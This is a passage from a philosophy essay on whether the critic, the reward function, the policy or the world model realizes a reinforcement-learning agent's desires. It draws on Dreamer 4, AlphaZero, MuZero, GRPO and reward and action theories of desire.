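An agent may still be able to work out its own reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, distinguish between rewards that the agent could compute from its own observations and rewards that an external observer supplies. The update rules are the same for both. If the exit of room B had a green sign above it, and the reward were 1 for passing under a green sign, an agent with a camera could compute its reward. It could not do so if the reward came from a person outside who pressed a button whenever the agent came out of B.

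Actor-critic training is also common for language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *AGPO* (2026) describes Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, as widely used for this training. PPO, which dates from 2017, has a learned critic and limits how far a single update can move the policy. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) outlines a procedure in which developers collect several responses to each prompt and ask people which they prefer. They then train a reward model on these judgements and use PPO to adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. The reward model and the critic are both networks that output a number for a piece of text, but the reward model scores a response, while the critic estimates that score partway through the response. After training,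 the language model can produce text without either of them.

### Training on imagined trajectories

The Dreamer agents, the first of which appeared in 2020, also use the critic only in training. Their policy and critic learn mostly from trajectories that the world model generates. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) explains that these agents do not plan at each step. The second version was the first agent to reach human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games by learning its behaviour purely inside its own world model.

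*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the fourth version, Dreamer 4. It learned from a fixed set of recordings to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It did not play the game during training.

Training has three phases. In the first, the world model learns to predict video, partly from recordings that include the player's actions. In the second, the agent gains a policy, which learns to imitate the actions in the recordings, and a reward predictor, which learns to reproduce the rewards that accompany them. The critic is added only in the third phase, when reinforcement learning begins. So by the end of the second phase, the agent can already play Minecraft to some extent without ever having had a critic.

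In the third phase, each imagined trajectory starts from a recorded scene. The policy picks an action, the world model generates what would follow, the policy picks another action, and so on. The reward predictor then attaches a reward to each imagined step and the critic attaches a value. Instead of the one-step target $r + \gamma V(s')$, the critic learns to predict a blend of short and long look-aheads called the $\lambda$-return. In the notation of the two-room example, it is

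$$R^\lambda(s) = r + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)V(s') + \lambda R^\lambda(s')\big]$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a world model imagines the trip from F through B to the exit, and correctly predicts the reward of 1. The $\lambda$-return at F is then $0.9 \times [(1-\lambda) \times 0.8 + \lambda \times 1]$. With $\lambda = 0$ this is 0.72, the one-step target from before. With $\lambda = 1$ it is 0.9, the full return, and the estimate for B drops out. In between, both the estimate for B and the predicted reward count.

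Imagined trajectories are finite, so the critic's estimate at the last step stands in for the rewards that would have come later. In a task like Minecraft, where a diamond may be thousands of actions away, this lets the policy learn that a step is worth taking even though no imagined trajectory containing it reaches the reward.

Dreamer 4 uses the critic's estimates more crudely than the one-step algorithm does. It subtracts the critic's value from the $\lambda$-return and keeps only the sign of the result. Going left from F would therefore have the same effect on the policy whether it exceeded the critic's estimate by 0.32 or 0.5. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the one learned by imitation, so the finished agent's behaviour depends partly on what the recorded players did, as well as on reward.

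A game or a person must have labelled the recordings with rewards at some point, but while the policy improves in this phase, its only rewards come from the predictor inside the agent. If the predictor mistakenly assigned a reward of 2 to leaving room E, the agent would learn to go right, and without new recordings nothing would correct the error. "The reward function" could therefore refer to the original rule or to the learned copy, and Hafner and colleagues describe the policy as maximizing the learned copy.

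Only the policy and the reward predictor receive a code that specifies the current task, such as collecting a particular item. The task can therefore influence the world model's predictions only through the agent's actions, so the same set of predictions about Minecraft can serve many different tasks. If the rest of the network also received the code, the world model might have learned that being set the task of finding diamonds makes diamonds appear.

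When Dreamer 4 acts, the large network that contains the world model encodes the scene, and the policy selects an action from that encoding. This process does not require the critic, the reward predictor or a simulation of the future.

### Search at decision time

A critic can help choose actions if the agent also has a model of what its actions lead to. At the fork, such an agent could look one step ahead, find that left leads to B and right to E, and compare $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ with $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. It would go left even if its policy favoured neither direction. If someone overwrote $V(B)$ with $-10$, this agent would go right the next time it reached the fork, without further learning.

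AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, does something similar on a much larger scale. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The rules of each game serve as its model, and it has a policy network and a value network, which here is the critic. (The two share most of their layers.) Before each move, AlphaZero runs many simulated continuations, and builds up a tree of the positions they reach. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the action with the highest score, where the score is roughly

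$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a|s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have taken action $a$ from $s$. $N(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number that have taken $a$ from $s$, and $c$ is a constant. The second term directs the search towards actions to which the policy gives high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries them. A simulation stops when it reaches a position that is new to the tree, and the critic's estimate for that position goes into the averages. After the last simulation, AlphaZero normally plays the move that the search tried most often.

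In the two-room example, after one simulation in each direction, the averages are 0.72 for left and 0.09 for right. The policy gives the two actions equal probability, so the second terms are equal and the next simulation goes left. It continues through B to the exit, finds a reward of 1 and returns 0.9. The average for left becomes $(0.72 + 0.9)/2 = 0.81$. The 0.72 came entirely from the critic's estimate, but the 0.9 didn't depend on the critic because the search had reached the reward. In chess, the end of the game is usually much too far away for the search to reach, so the choice of move depends heavily on the critic.

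AlphaZero's policy network learns to match how often the search tried each move, and its value network learns to predict who will win. The critic still influences what the policy learns by influencing the search, but the policy's update doesn't include $\delta$.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, replaces the rules of the game with a model that it learns from experience, and it plays Atari games as well as board games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a recent textbook, still counts it among the field's major families of methods. In AlphaZero, the rules compute the reward, both in real games and in simulated ones that reach the end. MuZero learns from rewards that the environment supplies, but its search uses rewards that its own model predicts. As in Dreamer, a rule outside the agent has a learned counterpart inside it, but MuZero keeps using this counterpart after training,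 every time it chooses an action.

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that use a model to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. AlphaZero meets that second standard when it searches, but it can also run with the search off, so that the policy network picks each move directly. A commenter on the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* counts AlphaZero without search as model-free, though still fairly goal-directed. The weights are the same either way, but the critic helps choose moves only when the search is on.

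### Training without a learned critic

PPO requires a critic, which adds significant computation and memory use for a language model, according to *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, avoids this overhead by not using a learned critic. Papers published in 2026 continue to build on GRPO, including *Beyond Policy Rollouts*, which trains language models on problems with automatically checkable answers.

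For each prompt, the language model writes a group of $k$ responses, and each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes how far each reward lies from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

The number $A_i$, called the advantage, takes the place of $\delta$. The update makes the tokens of that response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of about $-0.58$. If three of the four answers had been right, each correct answer would have had an advantage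 of only about 0.58. A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage on problems that the model usually fails.

If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, the advantage is formally 0/0, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Implementations such as the one in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage 0, so the group's rewards have no effect on the policy.

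The group's average partly replaces a critic. An average of 0.25 estimates the reward to expect from this prompt under the current policy, the same kind of estimate a perfectly trained critic would give at the start of a response. But GRPO calculates the average anew for each group and doesn't use it after the update. GRPO also has no estimates for the middle of a response. A critic's estimate can fall when the model makes a mistake in a proof, so the model can learn that the step was bad. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if the model makes a mistake and still reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake too.

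A functionalist could say that the averaging step performs a small part of the critic's role during training. But the step would be hard to describe as a lasting state of the agent, because it belongs to the training software and its only lasting effect is on the policy's weights.

The reward also comes from outside the model. In mathematics and programming, a checker usually assigns 1 to correct outputs and 0 to all others (*RLVR without Ineffective Samples*, 2026). The checker can test a program by running it. GRPO works equally well with a reward model trained on human preferences. In ordinary use, neither the checker nor the reward model runs, and the policy produces the text by itself, as it does in a language model trained with a critic.

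## Reward theories of desire: critic or reward function

On the reward theory, an agent's desires are states of whatever drives its learning, so the main candidates for the core realizer are the critic and the reward function. To find a language model's desires, a reward theorist would ask how its policy learned to write as it does, whereas an action theorist could look at what the policy is disposed to write.

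### Desire as a way of being organized

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defend the theory in their book *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that to desire something intrinsically is to constitute it as a reward, and that a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. Pober retells their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back when his partner approaches, the partner smiles, and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile, or the approval it signifies, was a reward for him, and he desired it.

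Arpaly and Schroeder reach this view by treating desire as a natural kind, by which they mean a kind that helps scientists explain and predict what goes on in the mind. They use the familiar effects of desire, such as action and pleasure, to find their common cause, and then define desire by the nature of that cause, much as chemists define water by its composition rather than its taste. They argue that in people the common cause is the reward system, a brain circuit that works mainly with dopamine.

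A learning signal lasts only a moment, but Ben wants his skates for months, even when he is asleep. Schroeder therefore identifies a standing desire with how the reward system is organized. If someone desires a thing, their reward system is set up so that representations of that thing, if they occur, will contribute to reward signals. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb, a representation of the skates to the switch, and the learning signal to the light. The desire exists even when there is no learning signal, just as the bulb exists when it is unlit.

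Means to an end can also produce learning signals, so Schroeder adds a condition to exclude them. An intrinsic desire must be able to keep producing reward signals without its association with anything else. If parking meters stopped taking coins, the father's coins would no longer affect his learning, but his daughter's welfare would keep rewarding him whatever else it led to. The condition is strict. By the end of his book, Schroeder counts even a desire for food as instrumental, because it varies with appetite and serves a standing desire for stable levels of blood sugar and salt. A reviewer of the book found this a stretch for a hungry child reaching for a roll.

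### The case for the critic

No published work seems to argue that the critic is the core realizer of an agent's desires. One can assemble an argument, though, from the reward theories and the account of core realizers:

1. If an actor-critic agent has intrinsic desires, they are standing states of the parts that drive its learning.
2. More exactly, they are the states that predict reward.
3. The part of the agent that predicts reward is the critic.
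4. The critic's state suffices for a desire only together with other parts, but those parts also do work that has nothing special to do with desire.
5. So the critic's state is the core realizer of the desire, and the other parts belong at most to the total realizer.

The first premise extends the reward theory to machines. Pober describes the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the computations between them, and an algorithm can match those. The premise would be false if desire were instead defined as a state of a dopamine circuit. Anyone who thinks desires are dispositions to act will reject it either way.

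Arpaly and Schroeder would reject the second premise, which comes from Pober's revised theory. The third is an engineering claim and only roughly true. A critic estimates the discounted sum of all future rewards, whereas Pober means the reward an organism can expect in the very near future. Dreamer and MuZero have a separate component that predicts the reward at a single step.

The fourth premise relies on uniqueness, Pober's criterion for the core. The agent's encoding of the scene serves the policy as well as the critic, a world model predicts much that is unrelated to reward, and the prediction error trains the policy too. If we exclude all three, the critic remains, but so does the reward function, which only assigns rewards. Uniqueness therefore doesn't decide between them, and only the second premise favours the critic.

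### Tan's pole-balancing machine

The published work closest to this argument is Tan's Brown University thesis, *Can machines have desires?* (2019). Tan argues that actor-critic models can plausibly have desires if the reward theory is true, and spends much of the thesis defending that theory. In one example, hospitalized heroin addicts pressed a lever three thousand times within 45 minutes to get a small dose of morphine, but would not do the same for saline. Subjects in a separate study took no pleasure in that dose of morphine and rated it worthless. Tan concludes that something can be a reward for a person without giving any pleasure, which makes it easier to believe that a machine could have rewards.

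Tan's machine performs CartPole, a standard exercise in which it balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart forwards or backwards. Its critic estimates the reward for each of the two actions, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and the actor is more likely to choose the action with the higher estimate. The machine then receives a reward $r$ and uses the error $\delta = r - V_i$ to correct the estimate for the chosen action.

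This differs from the standard algorithm in two ways. In one-step actor-critic, the critic's estimates train the policy but are not used to choose actions. Tan's error also leaves out the value of the next state, so the agent learns only about immediate rewards. In the two-room example, neither direction gives an immediate reward at the fork, so both of Tan's estimates there would settle at 0 and the agent would never learn to prefer left.

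Most of Tan's case still holds after these corrections. Its central claim is that the machine constitutes something as a reward because $r$ enters the error with a positive sign. A higher reward makes the error larger, which makes the machine more likely to repeat what it did. The same is true of the standard algorithm. Tan also has to show that the machine represents anything at all, and uses a theory from the philosopher Nicholas Shea to do so. On Shea's theory, a system's internal states have content if the system reliably produces some outcome in varied circumstances, if a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback explains this reliability, and if the system makes use of correlations between its internal states and the world. A standard agent that has learned to keep the pole up can meet all three conditions.

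The corrections change what gives the critic's estimates their content. For Tan, $V_1$ stands for an average payoff because the actor uses it as one when choosing. In the standard algorithm, only the learning rule uses the estimate, so any content it has must come from its role in learning. Tan can accept this, since the reward theory does not require desires to produce action. It is more awkward for anyone who holds that the critic's estimates move the agent to act.

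Tan's thesis considers $V_i$, $\delta$ and $r$ as representations and picks $r$ as the best candidate for a representation of reward, so it does not treat the critic as the part that makes something a reward. But $r$ is only a number, and a desire that the pole stay upright is about the pole. If a program outside the agent measures the pole's angle and sends the agent a 1, the 1 can drive learning without the agent representing the pole as upright. To find out what the agent wants, we would have to look at the rule that produced the number.

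### Received and expected reward

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that human desires are states of the reward system, but disagrees about which states. The system continually computes the reward that the organism is receiving now and the reward that it can expect next. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, desiring something consists in the system treating it as a reward when the organism receives it, whereas on Pober's revised theory it consists in the system predicting that the thing will be rewarding.

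Pober introduces the difference with two stories. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host. She loves them and from then on orders them whenever she can. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. The original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Pober thinks that Marge acquired a desire at the party and that Homer very much wanted his Milky Way.

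Pober offers a reply on behalf of the original theory. Perhaps Marge always wanted food that tastes like chicken and did not know that frog legs do. Homer may have wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. People often don't know exactly what they want, so neither story refutes the theory. But Pober objects that this reply gives Marge and Homer different desires from the ones we would naturally attribute to them.

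Pober's main argument is that desires must be active before we get what we desire, because they typically make us try to get it. Received reward registers only once we have it. He cites a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, in which monkeys could earn apple juice by pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, the monkeys' dopamine neurons produced a learning signal when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had mastered the task, the neurons produced the signal when the light blinked and not when the juice arrived, because the juice was now fully expected. The monkeys' expectation of reward therefore rose in time to help cause the lever press. Pober identifies an occurrent desire with this sort of activity. The standing desire is then the lasting state that such activity activates, so it must also be part of the system's predictions.

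On this theory, a monkey's desire for juice is the standing state that makes its reward system respond to cues for juice, such as the light. The desire is for the juice, not the light. Marge had no desire for frog legs before the party because nothing in her reward system predicted that she would like them. She also believed that she would hate them, but Pober does not count such beliefs as the relevant expectations, for which Homer's watering mouth is better evidence.

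Arpaly and Schroeder considered this alternative and rejected it, arguing that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers that beliefs and desires differ in how we should use them. Suppose he both believes and desires that Boston will be sunny tomorrow. If the day is overcast, he should give up the belief, but he has no such reason to give up the desire. If he had a machine that controlled the weather, he should use it to make the day sunny. Both states represent the same sunny day, so in his view a desire can have the content of a prediction as long as the organism does not treat it as one.

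Defenders of the original theory can also resist the argument from timing. They define desire by its connection with learning and regard its effects on action as inessential. What a monkey finds rewarding on receipt teaches it what to expect, and these expectations make it press the lever. A desire could therefore cause action through the expectations it has produced. Pober would reply that this puts the desire one step away from the state that moves the animal, when a functionalist could simply define desires as the typical causes of action.

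Addiction gives the original theory some independent support. Both sides accept the interpretation that addictive drugs make the reward system persistently overestimate how rewarding the next dose will be. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that addicts' motivation is out of proportion to their desire, and that this makes them less blameworthy. Pober accepts that this excuse fails on the revised theory, because there the inflated expectation is the desire. Anyone who thinks addicts can be driven to take a drug far more strongly than they want it therefore has a reason to prefer the original theory.

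### Marge and Homer at the fork

The two theories correspond to different terms in the agent's prediction error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. The original theory is about received reward, $r$, which comes from the reward function, so it favours the reward function as the core realizer. The revised theory is about expected reward, which corresponds to the two values, $V(s')$ and $V(s)$. These come from the critic, so the revised theory favours the critic.

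One could put the agent from the two-room example in Homer's position. Suppose it has learned to go left almost every time, and its critic correctly estimates $V(B) = 1$ and $V(E) = 0$. Someone then changes the reward function so that leaving room E gives a reward of 1 and leaving room B gives none. The agent goes left as usual, leaves B and gets no reward. The error is $0 - 1 = -1$, the counterpart of Homer's disappointment. If the agent then happens to go right, it leaves E with an error of $1 - 0 = 1$, and its position is like Marge's after the first bite.

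According to the original theory, the agent has wanted to leave room E since the moment of the change, though nothing inside the agent was different. According to the revised theory, it wanted to leave room B until its estimates reflected the change. The second description seems better because it explains why we would call the first morning's result a disappointment, and because it does not imply that someone could change what an agent wants by editing a file the agent has not yet encountered.

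Pober's argument from timing does not work for an ordinary actor-critic agent. The critic predicts the reward before it arrives, as the monkey's reward system does, but the agent goes left because of the preferences stored in its policy, which would have the same effect if the critic were missing. The argument works better for AlphaZero and MuZero, where the critic's estimates help to select the next move.

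A defender of the critic could say that its estimates move the ordinary agent indirectly, because they trained the policy's preferences. But Arpaly and Schroeder could have defended the reward function equally well with the same reply, since the reward function trained the critic. If causing action through earlier training is enough, both parts qualify, and if it isn't, neither does. Either way, the argument from timing gives no reason to prefer the critic.

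### The critic and the value of means

Reward theories are theories of intrinsic desire, but a critic also assigns high values to mere means, such as the tunnel that leads to diamonds. *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas 2023) illustrates the difference between reward and value with coffee. Drinking it may be intrinsically desirable, which is what Haas means by "rewarding". Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high value because it leads to the coffee. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz 2024) reports that recent work applying reinforcement learning to decision-making suggests people may represent both the instrumental expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes.

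The fork is like the grinding of the beans. If the agent always goes left, and the reward for leaving room B is 1 again, the critic's correct estimate for the fork is 0.9, although nothing the agent does there earns a reward. Suppose a second agent gets a reward of 0.9 for going left at the fork and nothing afterwards. Its critic's correct estimate for the fork is also 0.9, even though the left turn is rewarding in itself for this agent and the fork matters to the first agent only as a route to the exit of room B.

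By Block's criterion, the core is whatever distinguishes a state from the relevant alternatives. If we compare an intrinsic desire to turn left with an instrumental one, the estimate for the fork can't be the core, because it doesn't differ. The reward function does. The rest of the critic also differs, since the first agent's estimate for room B is 1 and the second agent's is 0. With both estimates, we can work out the reward for going left by rearranging the formula for the prediction error, on the assumption that the critic is accurate and the error is therefore 0:

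$$r = V(F) - \gamma V(B)$$

This gives $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$ for the first agent and $0.9 - 0.9 \times 0 = 0.9$ for the second. So someone can use an accurate critic to separate ends from means, but only if they also know that going left leads to room B, which is information that a world model contains and an ordinary critic does not.

The critic also does poorly on Schroeder's condition that an intrinsic desire must not depend on associations. Suppose a builder redirects the left-hand corridor to an empty room, where the episode ends without a reward. With a step size of 0.5, the first agent's estimate for the fork falls from 0.9 to 0.45 after one trip and to 0.225 after two, and it keeps falling towards 0. The fork's high value depended on its association with room B. Room B's own value also depends on an association, because the agent earns its reward by leaving the room. Once it has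 left, the episode is over and the value is 0, so the critic never assigns a high value to *having got* what the agent was after.

Pober has a better answer to this than Schroeder does. He says we should not equate cues with instrumental desires. The light that predicts juice is a sign that triggers the monkey's desire for juice, and is neither an end nor a means for the monkey. Similarly, the 0.9 at the fork could be part of a desire to leave room B rather than a desire for the fork. The fork activates that desire because it is a cue for the exit.

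For this to work, however, something has to connect the cue with the thing desired. Pober requires a real association in the brain between the two, because otherwise the response to the light would not be part of a desire for juice in particular. The critic's number for the fork has no such connection. It came from the estimate for room B, but it would have been the same if it had come from another room with the same value. An agent with a world model can represent the exit as what follows from going left, and its desire could then be for the exit. The world model is therefore at least part of the total realizer. In an agent without one, the critic predicts reward, but nothing in the critic determines what the reward would be for.

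### A core outside the agent

The reward function has neither of these problems. It rewards leaving room B but not reaching the fork, and it would still reward leaving B if the fork disappeared. It specifies what the reward is for, and it stays in place when nothing is happening, as a standing desire should. The difficulty is that most agents do not contain their reward function.

Strictly, an agent with an external reward function lacks something that the reward theory of desire, as its defenders state it, requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the theory as the view that an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. A game that adds a point to the score when the agent leaves room B does not use the agent's representations to do so. The agent could receive the point even if it were unable to tell one room from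 another.

We could relax the requirement and accept that the realizer is radically wide, with a core that lies outside the agent. But this case is stranger than Wilson's bank withdrawal, because most of the core of a withdrawal is something the customer does, while no part of the reward function is something the agent does. If a person outside the maze presses a reward button whenever the agent leaves room B, the core of the agent's desire would be a disposition of that person, and we would naturally say that she wants the agent to leave room B. If a thousand agents learned from the same button, that one disposition would be the core of each agent's desire.

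Alternatively, we could draw the agent's boundary differently. Sutton and Barto's rule, which assigns to the environment whatever the agent cannot change at will, works well for specifying a learning problem, but it would be a bad way to decide what belongs to a person. Nora cannot decide at will what her reward system treats as rewarding. If that put her reward system outside her, all her desires would have radically wide realizers on the original theory.

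Learning theorists seem to use "agent" for something smaller than the individual who has the desires. In an animal, the computation of reward happens inside the individual but outside what learning theorists call the agent. This doesn't show that a game's scoring code is part of the machine that plays it. Haas points out that rewards can come from outside the machine without causing trouble in machine learning, because researchers use them to communicate what the machine should achieve. Animals have no such researcher. The taste of an apple arrives through the ordinary senses, and the animal itself has to turn it into a reward.

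Reinforcement learning theory gives little more help with the boundary. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has concentrated on modelling environments rather than agents. Craver's test of mutual manipulability doesn't settle where the boundary lies either. The reward function passes the test, because changing it eventually changes the agent's behaviour, and making the agent turn right makes the function return 0 instead of 1. But a door at the exit of room B would also pass, because jamming it would change what the agent learns to do, and the agent opens it by leaving. The test identifies things that interact closely with an agent's behaviour, and many of those are parts of its surroundings.

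### Learned rewards

Some agents have something like a reward function inside them. Dreamer 4 has a reward predictor, which works from the agent's own encoding of the scene and supplies all the rewards in the last phase of training. The agent fits Schroeder's definition almost word for word, because it is organized so that a representation of a diamond contributes to a learning signal. On the original theory, the core for this agent therefore lies entirely inside the individual.

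Arpaly and Schroeder say that desires can't be mere predictions, but this doesn't rule out a reward predictor, because its function changes during training. While it learns from the recordings, it predicts the rewards in them and can be wrong. When the policy later learns from imagined trajectories, the predictor's output is the reward. On the original theory, an agent whose predictor mistakenly rewarded dirt would therefore desire dirt, whatever its designers intended.

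MuZero also uses its learned rewards to choose actions. At the fork, its search could reach the imagined exit of room B and find a predicted reward of 1. This state responds to the exit itself rather than to a cue for it, so it distinguishes ends from means. It is also active before the agent moves, as Pober's argument from timing requires. In an agent like MuZero, the learned reward model is therefore a better candidate than the critic for the core of an intrinsic desire. The critic stands in for predicted rewards too far ahead for the search to reach.

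A reward function can also be partly inside the agent's model of the world and partly outside it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes someone who thinks of eating a salty cracker. A learned part of the brain predicts that the plan will result in eating salt. The brainstem, which gets information about salt levels directly from the body, then rewards the thought if the person is short of salt. Byrnes's account of the brain is speculative, but a designer could build an agent this way. The reward for a thought would then depend on both what the agent had learned and a fixed rule, and it would be arbitrary to assign the desire to only one of them.

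### Separating reward from desire

Byrnes mainly wants to separate the reward function from desire altogether. He asks us to imagine an agent called DEDRA, who starts with no desires, and a demon that sees the reward signal and can edit her desires. When DEDRA gives something 10 points of desire and it brings a reward of −5, the demon adjusts her desires to reduce the discrepancy. The demon does not understand the world, so it follows crude rules, such as changing how much DEDRA desires whatever she was thinking about at the time. In a real system, DEDRA's desires correspond to the learned value function and the learned reward model, and the demon corresponds to the learning algorithm.

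On this view the system maximizes reward, but only DEDRA has desires, and she need not desire reward. Byrnes describes the reward function as a thing in the world, whereas DEDRA's desires are about items in her model of the world. Once some item predicts a reward well, the prediction errors disappear and the editing stops. A child who has learned that candy predicts a certain reward will want candy. If she later learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward, she doesn't automatically start to want those signals, because no error is left to correct.

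One argument against the reward function as the core is that two agents with the same reward function can seem to want different things. Suppose that leaving room B gives a reward of 1 because there is a green sign over the exit. One agent's critic has learned to respond to the sign and another's to the left-hand room. The sign and the room always go together during training, so the agents behave alike. If someone then moves the sign to room E, the first critic will assign value to E and the second will still assign it to B. It is natural to say that the agents wanted different things all along, and that the difference was in what they had learned. An original reward theorist could insist that both wanted to pass under the sign and that the second agent had a false belief about how to do it. But an agent with only a critic and a policy may have no separate beliefs that could be false.

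*Reward is not the optimization target* draws a similar distinction for agents without a world model. It calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses, for example, a reward without pizza over pizza without a reward. Knowing that an agent learned from rewards for eating pizza is not enough to tell which it would choose.

Byrnes's support for the critic is limited, though. He uses "desire" for everything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another, including the urge to smoke another cigarette, so he does not need to distinguish ends from means. He is also discussing agents that plan with a world model and a value function. His DEDRA acts on her desires, whereas the critic of a one-step actor-critic agent does not select actions.

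In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what in humans corresponds to the reward function of reinforcement learning. It would have to be simple enough to train us from birth and also be what we are ultimately trying to achieve, the two roles that have made reward look so much like desire. He argues that no single thing plays both roles. Innate signals from food, sex and injury could train us, but if they were also our goal, we would pursue science and love only as means to more of those signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. Adult goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, are more plausible as what we aim at, but we have to acquire them, presumably by learning, and that learning would itself need a goal.

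His solution is that reward signals are evidence about a quantity our minds represent, which he calls basic value, as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. Other evidence can also inform us about basic value. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without eating one and regretting it. A person who understood that a button produced pleasant signals artificially could discount them, as we discount an optical illusion.

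If this is right, the critic's failure to distinguish means from ends looks less serious. According to de Font-Reaulx, nothing has terminal or instrumental value full stop, and every motivational state aims to track expected basic value. In people, then, the counterparts of a critic's estimates would be central to motivation, and we should not expect a separate store of intrinsic desires. An opponent might ask what could make reward signals misleading if basic value is only a quantity in the mind. De Font-Reaulx replies that we could explain the psychology of someone who optimizes for holiness even if nothing in the world were holy, and he leaves open whether anything makes our estimates of basic value accurate.

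However, de Font-Reaulx's proposal is about humans, and he contrasts us with standard reinforcement learning. There, the same number $r$ both trains the agent and defines what it should maximize. He does describe an algorithm that would fit his view. It uses the usual update rule but treats each reward as a noisy observation of a hidden quantity. It converges on the right values if the observations are correct on average, but it would not if the hidden quantity were healthy eating and the signal were sugar. An ordinary critic has no hidden quantity to estimate, so if its training rewards sugar, an estimate that ranks cake above vegetables is accurate.

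## The case for the policy or the world model

Reward theorists look for an agent's desires in whatever drives its learning. According to the action theory, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, and learning is only how the agent acquired its dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the theory with Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". A woman who craves a mango may not try to get one if she doesn't feel like going to the shop, but she would get one if it were more convenient. Action theorists identify her desire with that disposition.

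### The part that selects the action

In an ordinary actor-critic agent, the disposition to act depends most directly on the policy. Suppose the agent from the two-room example has learned to go left at the fork 99 times out of 100. Two numbers in its policy fix that probability. If someone swapped them, the agent would go right 99 times out of 100, starting with its next trip. An equally drastic change to the critic wouldn't affect the agent's choices until the agent had learned from the changed critic.

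So on the action theory, the policy's state is the core realizer. The encoding of what the agent observes belongs to the non-core part, since the agent has to recognize the fork before it can turn left there. The power supply is a background condition. Once training is over, the disposition no longer needs the critic, so the critic is part of the desire's history, like the reward function and the learning procedure, rather than a background condition.

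The action theorist can also argue from Dreamer 4, in which only the policy receives the code for the current task when the agent acts. If the same agent is placed in the same scene, once with the code for diamonds and once with the code for iron, the only internal difference before it moves is in the policy. By Block's criterion, the policy is therefore the core realizer.

Pober's criterion is less favourable to the policy, because it excludes parts that also have other functions. The policy produces every movement an agent makes, including any that serve no desire.

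### Radioman and the wrong cupboard

Warren Quinn's best-known objection to the action theory is the case of Radioman. In Pober's retelling, Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for doing it. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on, but the simple action theory implies that he does.

The one-step agent resembles Radioman. It turns left at the fork, but nothing in its policy represents where left leads or marks the exit of room B as good. This does not refute the claim that the policy is the core, since a core realizer need not suffice for the whole state. But if we ask what distinguishes a desire from a compulsion like Radioman's, then by Block's criterion the core must be whatever Radioman lacks, since both involve a disposition to act.

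An action theorist can ask for more detail about Radioman. On the more careful version of the theory, someone who wants the radio on will do whatever he *believes* is likely to turn it on, such as looking for a socket if it is unplugged, or buying batteries. If Radioman only ever turns knobs, he has a tic, and the theorist can deny that he has a desire. If he would do these other things too, it is less odd to say that he wants the radio on, even if we can't see the point of having it on.

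We can test agents in the same way. Suppose the corridors are swapped, so that the right one now leads to room B. An agent that wanted to leave room B, and knew about the swap, would go right. The one-step agent would keep turning left until trial and error changed its policy, because it has no component that could store this fact. So on the careful version, its disposition is not a desire to leave room B. A large policy network does better if it can obtain diamonds from thousands of different scenes, by digging in some and climbing in others. Its disposition is organized around diamonds rather than one movement, so the difference between a tic and a desire may be a matter of degree.

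Habits fall somewhere between the two. Suppose Nora moves her tea to the right-hand cupboard but keeps opening the left-hand one for a week. She wants tea, but has no desire to look at the plates in the left-hand cupboard. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) compares agents without a world model to System 1, the fast and automatic side of human thinking, and agents that plan with a model to the slower System 2. On that comparison, the one-step agent turns left much as Nora opens the left-hand cupboard.

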